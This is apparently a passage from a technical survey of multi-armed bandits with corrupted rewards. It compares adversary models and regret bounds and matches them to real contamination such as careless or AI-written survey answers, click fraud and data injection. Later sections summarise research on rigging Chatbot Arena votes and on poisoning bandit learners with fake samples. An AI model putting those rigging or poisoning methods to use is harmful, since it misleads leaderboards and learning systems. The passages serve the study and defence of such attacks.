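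How well a learner can limit the regret added by corruption depends on how much regret it accepts without an attack. If it accepts regret of order √T, an attacker with a budget C of order √T can make regret linear in T, so the regret added by corruption must grow at least like C². Wang and colleagues achieve regret of √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. Each phase of their algorithm is twice as long as the previous one and assumes half the corruption budget. The algorithm may eliminate the best arm in a late phase, but by then the remaining arms are nearly as good.

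A second algorithm runs about log₂ T copies of the elimination algorithm, each set for a different budget, and uses another bandit algorithm to choose among them. One version has regret of order √(KC)·T^(2/3). Ignoring logarithms and constants, with ten arms and a million rounds, its guarantee is meaningful for budgets up to about 1,000, compared with about 316 for the first algorithm. But even with a budget of 1, its bound is about 31,600, ten times the first algorithm's √(KT). Bogunovic and colleagues had suggested that a learner might gain robustness in this way and left the idea for later work.

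### Seeing, choosing and paying

The adversaries with a budget differ from those of Altschuler and colleagues in what they see, what they choose and what limits them.

| Adversary | What it sees | What it chooses | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Nothing during the run | The distributions of the planted values | Each sample is false with probability ε |
| Prescient | All true rewards and corruption indicators, past and future | The planted values | Each sample is false with probability ε |
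| Malicious | The same as the prescient adversary | The planted values, and which true rewards are false more often | Each sample is false with probability ε on average |
| Budget, acting before the draw | All arms' true rewards so far, past pulls, current probabilities | The rounds, the arms and the size of each change | The largest changes of all rounds add up to at most C |
| Budget, acting after the pull | Past rounds, the arm just pulled and its true reward | The rounds and the size of each change | The changes to observed rewards add up to at most C |

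The two families cannot be ranked from weak to strong, even by what their adversaries see. The prescient adversary knows future rewards, and neither budget adversary does. But the values the prescient adversary plants cannot depend on the learner's private coin tosses, while the budget adversary that acts after the pull has seen the result of those tosses.

### Why neither family contains the other

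Corruption at a constant contamination rate can exceed any fixed budget. At ε = 0.1, about 1,000 of 10,000 samples are false, and the number grows with the length of the run. The planted values can also be any size. The respondent in department B who wrote 120,000 instead of 120 changed one reply by almost 120 million, twelve times the budget Pat allowed above.

A budget, on the other hand, allows corruption that would almost never occur if a coin flip with probability ε decided whether each reward was corrupted. With C = 20 and rewards between 0 and 1, an adversary can completely falsify the first 20 rewards. With coin flips at ε = 0.1, the chance that the first 20 rewards are all corrupted is 1 in 10²⁰. The adversary can also change every reward slightly. A budget of 50 spread evenly over 10,000 rounds changes each reward by only 0.005, but the contamination rate is 100 percent because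 every reward is changed.

Gupta and colleagues describe the contamination model of Altschuler and colleagues as weaker than their own. It is weaker in that a coin flip decides which rounds are corrupted, while the adversary in Gupta and colleagues' model chooses them. But the description overlooks that the adversary in Altschuler and colleagues' model can set false rewards outside the range from 0 to 1, which Gupta and colleagues do not allow.

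For rewards in that range, a contamination rate ε translates into a budget of slightly more than εT, because each false reward uses at most 1 unit of the budget. The translation is rarely useful, because regret of order KC becomes KεT, while a learner that always pulls an arm with gap Δ has regret of only ΔT. With ten arms and gaps of 0.1, the bound is smaller than ΔT only if ε is below about 1 percent, even if the constant in the bound is 1.

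*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) combines features of both families. C limits the number of corrupted rounds rather than the total change. The adversary picks these rounds in advance and may set their rewards as it likes before the learner acts. It may also falsify the context, the information the learner receives about a round before choosing.

### Corruption in linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of d known features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Because the arms share these weights, pulling one also gives information about others. Papers on linear bandits call an adversary weak if it commits to its changes before the learner draws an arm, and strong if it chooses them afterwards.

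Bogunovic and colleagues studied an attacker that knows the true weights and sees both the chosen arm and the random noise in its reward. Against this attacker, even a learner that knows C must lose on the order of dC on some problems. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm's loss from corruption was of order d^(3/2)·C, and a 2022 algorithm by Jiafan He and colleagues reduced it to order dC.

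Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, settled a harder version, in which an adversary also picks new weights in every round. Their attacker sees the drawn arm and its genuine, noisy reward. The usual algorithms for rewards that change between rounds divide each observed reward by the probability of drawing that arm, to make up for how rarely some arms are drawn. If an arm has probability 0.01, a change of 1 in its reward moves the estimate by 100. A weak adversary gains nothing from this on average, because the learner draws the arm only once in 100 rounds, but a strong one can save its budget for the rounds when the arm is drawn.

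Di and Gu's algorithm limits the influence of each observation in a way that does not depend on these probabilities. For K arms and a known budget, its regret is of order

√(dT·log K) + dC,

up to logarithms, so the corruption term matches the lower bound. Against a weak adversary, a 2024 algorithm that they cite has a corruption term of only √d times the budget. With 100 features, each unit of budget thus costs about 100 against a strong adversary and 10 against a weak one. (The weak adversary's budget also counts changes to arms the learner does not draw.)

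*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) studies rewards of varying precision, such as click rates based on different numbers of page views. The adversary can see the chosen arm, set the reward's precision, see the true reward and then falsify it. The learner receives the correct precision but the falsified reward. A click rate based on a million views would normally get a large weight because it looks reliable, but a large weight also magnifies any falsification. The algorithm therefore reduces the weight of observations about which its existing data provide little information. It needs to know C, and its loss from corruption is of order dκC, where κ is large if the expected reward responds only weakly to the features somewhere in the permitted range. The paper's lower bound is dC, which leaves a gap of a factor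 of κ.

*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) studies a weak adversary, which may know the learner's policy and the past but not the current draw. The set of available arms changes from round to round, and each set depends on the one before. For an unknown budget C, the regret is of order d√T + d^(3/2)·C, without the C² term found in the bounds for an attacker that acts after the learner chooses.

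### Confidence intervals from corrupted runs

A user may also want confidence intervals for the arms' mean rewards after a run. The usual intervals can fail even without corruption, because the rewards influence how often the learner pulls each arm. In *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) modified EXP3 so that its average sampling probabilities settle to predictable values and no arm's probability falls below a fixed minimum. The usual intervals are then valid in long runs.

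They prove that this remains true under corruption if the budget grows more slowly than √T. As in the model of Lykouris and colleagues, their adversary sees the losses of all arms in a round, and the largest change it makes to any of them counts against its budget. To prepare for a budget of K·T^β, with β below one half, the learner has to raise the floor, and its regret grows to order K·T^(½+β), up to logarithmic factors.

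A rough calculation explains the limit of √T. With random draws, a budget of C moves an arm's average by about C/T, while the average has a random error of at least order 1/√T. The shift is negligible compared with the error only if C is much smaller than √T.

How far the budget can move an arm's average reward depends on whether the adversary acts before or after the learner chooses. For three arms, a million rounds and β = ¼, the budget is about 95, and each arm gets at least 1.8 percent of the pulls, or about 18,000. Corruption that the adversary must place before the learner chooses moves an average by roughly 0.0001. An adversary that acts afterward could put the whole budget into the rewards of one arm that was pulled 18,000 times, moving its average by 0.005. If that arm's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, this shift is larger than the standard error of 0.004, so the usual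 confidence interval would miss the true mean far more often than its stated level implies.

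## Which real-world corruption fits which adversary

The source of the false rewards determines whether a rate, a cap or a budget describes a real problem. Altschuler and colleagues suggest that the oblivious adversary fits drug trials, surveys and tests of unfinished software, the prescient one fits stored data, and the malicious one fits hackers. Niss and Tewari add malware that clicks on advertisements. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues mention a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that tricks a learner into selling more ads.

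These are all motivating examples, and none of the three papers documents an attack on a bandit algorithm in use. The best field measurements come from online surveys, but they measure only how many answers are suspect, not how those answers affect an adaptive learner.

### Where the figure of 2 to 30 percent comes from

Niss and Tewari write that 2 to 30 percent of participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, give low-quality answers even after researchers have screened out fraudulent participants. The three studies they cite counted different things:

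- Necka, Cacioppo and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors*, excluded 22 of 870 MTurk participants, or 2.5 percent (the paper prints 2.25). The grounds were failed attention checks, being under 18 or answering from outside the United States. Everyone had at least 1,000 approved tasks behind them, so the figure describes experienced workers.
- Ryan (2018), in *Data contamination on MTurk*, judged at least 9.4 percent of 1,097 responses to a political experiment fraudulent. About 30 percent of the participants also produced unusable scores on a timed association test, compared with 3 percent in a parallel sample from elsewhere.
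- The third study checked internet addresses and asked about rare traits, and found about a quarter of 2,000 responses untrustworthy.

The range therefore mixes carelessness with fraud, although Niss and Tewari describe it as what remains after screening for fraud. For surveys in general, they cite a review that puts careless answers at 1 to 30 percent, most often 8 to 12 percent, so the rate of one in ten in Pat's survey is typical. The review also concludes that careless answers are generally not a random sample, which is a problem for the oblivious and prescient models.

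### Answers written by AI

Four studies from 2026 measured how often AI writes or helps to write survey answers. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed this directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on the survey platform Prolific with their 712,930 submissions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short privacy survey in summer 2025 and flagged people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI.

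The other two studies looked for AI agents, programs that can complete a survey without a human. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used tests that separate humans from agents. The table's platform figures for this second study come from the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

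| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | Not studied | 1% (Prolific) |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants who probably used AI | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as agents | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Participants who failed the AI tests | 40% | 6% (Prolific), 10% (CloudResearch) |

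None of these figures is exactly ε. Sehgal and colleagues could see only ChatGPT use, while most of their workers also used other AI services. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 2.4 percent of verified humans also failed the tests. The agents that Gordon and colleagues detected behaved more like scripted bots than language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* (2026) reports that Prolific funded that study and built its detector. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the detector.

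### Survey answers against the assumptions

Pat has to supply an upper bound on ε, and small studies make it hard to choose one. The 8 percent that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 19 percent. At 2 percent, Pat could tell the two departments apart whichever of the three adversaries was corrupting the data. At 19 percent, a malicious adversary could make them look identical, and an oblivious one could make them look almost identical.

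On MTurk, ε may exceed one half, in which case the median gives no protection. But a count of suspect answers may overstate ε, because some people only use a chatbot to tidy up their wording. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that just 2.6 percent of their MTurk participants were valid. *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) calls that claim radically misleading because the study's own methods led to unusually poor data. Sulik estimates 5 to 10 percent junk, depending on the platform. *Data Quality*, a textbook chapter by the platform CloudResearch, puts fraud below 5 percent on platforms that vet their participants and at 30 to 40 percent on MTurk and typical market panels. CloudResearch has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the independent studies also find large differences, so Pat can change ε considerably by choosing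 where to recruit.

Whether someone answers falsely can also depend on the true answer. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2016) showed in four MTurk studies that a substantial number of people misstate their demographics or possessions to qualify for a survey. Those who already qualify have no such reason to lie. Only the malicious adversary can produce this pattern, even though no one is hacking the survey.

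Such lies can push ε above one half among the people admitted to a survey. Suppose 5 percent of people own a product, and a tenth of the rest falsely claim to own it. Then 9.5 percent of all answers are false, but about two thirds of the people who get into a survey of owners are lying.

Unequal corruption rates across arms can also change which arm has the highest average. Fraudulent respondents tend to be agreeable. The Association for Psychological Science reports that they answer yes more often than no, and a group of 47 fake respondents in Ryan's data never gave a candidate either of the two lowest ratings. If the same share of raters gives every maths explanation a 9 out of 10, the average ratings move closer together but keep their order. But if one explanation deserves a 7 and 5 percent of its raters carelessly give it a 9, while another deserves a 6.8 and 20 percent do so, their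 averages are 7.10 and 7.24, and the worse explanation ranks higher. *Careless Responding* makes the related point that careless answers in psychology often create or inflate an apparent effect instead of just adding noise.

Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help in longer and better-paid studies, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. Explanations that take longer to read could therefore receive more false ratings.

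False answers also cluster. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 21 of the 408 workers made 64 percent of the assisted submissions, about 217 each, while the others averaged seven. This clustering does little harm if each person answers once, but if the same people keep coming back, false answers are no longer independent over time. Xu and Malkin traced 20 of their 49 MTurk participants to closely related internet addresses. Ryan found identical answers that arrived at the same moment from different accounts. One account's answer included a detail from a version of a video that the account had not received, so one person or program was probably using several accounts.

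### Recording errors in drug trials

Recording errors most closely match the oblivious adversary. A nurse who swaps two digits turns a blood pressure of 120 into 210. The model allows the false value to depend on the true one, as it does here, and the chance of a slip is probably independent of the true value. Altschuler and colleagues note that blood pressure can vary widely while most patients' values lie fairly close to the median, and the median works well under these conditions.

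The fit is worse if a device fails more often at high pressures, because corruption then depends on the true value. A device that reads 3 points too high for everyone does not fit at all, because every reading is wrong. ε is then 100 percent, and a corruption budget would have to grow with every patient. The treatments still rank in the same order if all patients use the same device. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also warn that successive rewards from one arm may be correlated in a clinical trial, as they would be if a laboratory spoiled a whole batch of samples.

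Altschuler and colleagues give no error rate for drug trials. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* also uses drug testing as an example, but its source on contaminated samples is a 2007 report on trials of educational interventions. The 10 percent contamination in its drug experiment is an assumption.

### Software tests with unfixed bugs

A company that tests new features wants to know how users will respond once it has fixed the bugs. That later response is the true reward, and a bug that distorts today's response replaces it with a false value. Altschuler and colleagues treat this as oblivious corruption, but again give no measured rate of corruption.

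Bugs usually affect one version more than another, so the contamination rate differs between arms. The guarantees still hold if ε is at least as high as the highest rate, because the model allows corrupted values that look exactly like genuine ones. But the resulting plan is overly cautious. In Pat's survey, if 2 percent of department A's replies and 15 percent of department B's were false, the worst oblivious corruption would leave a difference of 14.2 thousand between the medians. Assuming 15 percent for both departments reduces that difference to 6.4 thousand, so the plan requires about five times as many replies.

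Bugs that affect only some users are harder to handle. If an app crashes only on old phones, it distorts the responses of people with old phones, who may like the feature more or less than others do. The corruption then depends on the true reward, as in the malicious model.

Some bugs delete data instead of falsifying them. Necka and colleagues lost part of their demographic data to a survey error and report sex for only 707 of 848 MTurk participants. The observation equation has no term for a missing reward, but if the software stores a zero in its place, that zero is a corrupted reward.

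### Clicks by malware

One of the two kinds of false ad clicks that Niss and Tewari describe comes from people who click on ads they don't care about, by hand or with a browser app, to hide their real interests. If they click on every ad alike, this is oblivious corruption with the same planted value in every arm, and the ads' average click rates keep their order.

Malware that clicks only on one company's ads does more damage. Suppose a fixed share of page views comes from infected computers, which always click on the favoured ad and never on its rival. This is still the oblivious adversary, with a single coin toss each round deciding whether both arms are corrupted. If real visitors click on the favoured ad 3 percent of the time and on its rival 5 percent of the time, as with the two headlines, then infecting just under 2 percent of page views makes the ads look equally good. The model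 fits less well when the operator switches the malware on and off, because the false clicks then come in bursts.

Field studies provide little information about the absolute rate. *Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration* (2025) tested a fraud filter on a live advertising system for seven days. The share of fraudulent clicks was 3.59 percent lower than in a control group over the same days, and the total number of clicks was 3.78 percent lower. These relative differences are not enough to calculate ε, and the test did not measure whether fraud had misled a learning algorithm.

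*When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) studies fraud in Android apps only in China, because industry reports put fraud rates there well above those in other regions. An ad that runs mainly in one region may therefore have a different contamination rate from competing ads. In a test, the paper's detector caught 91 of 100 fraudulent logs and flagged none of 100 genuine ones. A filter like this lowers ε, but the fraud it misses may be what most resembles real behaviour.

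### Fake reviews and rigged votes

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for AI language models. A visitor compares answers from two anonymous models, which the site picks at random, and votes for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examined how an attacker could promote a particular model. The obvious way is to recognise its answers, for example by a watermark, and always vote for it. But the site had over 190 models, and each appeared in only about 1 percent of comparisons, so casting 500 votes for the chosen model would take around 50,000 comparisons.

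A second strategy uses the site's Elo ratings, in which a vote on any pair of models can affect the rank of a third. In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The simulations do not show that anyone has rigged the live site.

Even 1,000 false votes would be only 0.06 percent of that history. That rate would not endanger Pat's survey, where each department's median depends only on its own replies, but on a leaderboard, false votes on one pair of models can also affect other models. The attacker also sees both answers before voting, so the closest match is the budget adversary that acts after the pull, although a standard bandit model has no counterpart to the effect on models outside the pair.

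Fake reviews also differ in that they add to the genuine reviews without replacing any. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic for an attacker to alter rewards in every round. Their attacker inserts a limited number of fake samples into the learner's history, each within the normal range of rewards. They prove that these samples can make a class of bandit algorithms choose the attacker's preferred arm in nearly all rounds, with an attack cost that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

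### A campaign against one department

Suppose Pat recruits through an open platform, and someone who wants to discredit department A controls 300 accounts there. These accounts answer first, and each reports a salary of 5 thousand. All other replies are genuine. Pat ranks the departments by median salary, using successive elimination at δ = 5 percent.

By the 300th sweep, the campaign's 300 false replies have led Pat to drop department A without seeing a genuine reply from it. A's observed median is then 5 thousand and B's is about 80 thousand, and the gap exceeds the elimination threshold, which has shrunk to 67 thousand. A bound of ε = 0.1 had looked safe because Pat would need about 3,100 replies from each department without the campaign, so 300 false replies would be 9.7 percent of A's total and 4.8 percent of the whole survey.

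The campaign breaks two assumptions, because all the false replies concern one department and all come at the start. Niss and Tewari's cap does not describe it either, since even the first false reply would exceed the cap. The model of Zeng and colleagues matches the attack if the false salaries stay within the permitted range.

The budget model offers a defence. If the form accepts only salaries from 30 to 154 thousand, 300 false replies can change the total by at most 37.2 million. Pat can rank the departments by their means and widen the confidence intervals to allow for that amount. With at most 20,000 questionnaires, Pat would then correctly drop department B after about 7,400 replies from each department, compared with about 1,500 if Pat assumed that every reply was genuine. But Pat has to guess the size of the campaign in advance.

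Waiting also helps. If Pat collects 3,100 replies from each department before comparing the medians, the false replies lower A's median by only about 5.4 thousand, and A is still well ahead. Uniform exploration, which looks wasteful when all corruption is random, resists this attack because it involves no early decisions.

### Stored data and selective hackers

Altschuler and colleagues illustrate the prescient adversary with data that already exist but have not yet reached the learner. An intruder who can read the whole file has the foresight that the model assumes. But the model also assumes that chance determines which entries can be corrupted, and an intruder who can edit any entry would be unlikely to choose entries at random. The model fits better if a database spreads its records at random over ten servers and the intruder can read all ten but change the data on only one.

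An intruder who can choose the entries freely is at least as strong as the malicious adversary. If the intruder's choice depends on the whole file, nasty noise is the right model. Pat should plan for the malicious adversary's larger bias unless something prevents the intruder from choosing the entries.

The malicious definition allows the hackers in the example to try harder on some values than on others, and so to succeed more often on those values. But hackers learn from their successes, and a company may close the security hole after the first successful attack. Both make the chance of corruption depend on earlier rounds, which the malicious model doesn't allow.

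An attacker's effort is also limited. A hacker with 1,000 hours who can falsify one record per hour corrupts 10 percent of a file of 10,000 records but 0.1 percent of a file of a million. For bounded rewards, a corruption budget describes this hacker better than a fixed corruption rate, and the damage to an average shrinks as genuine data accumulate.
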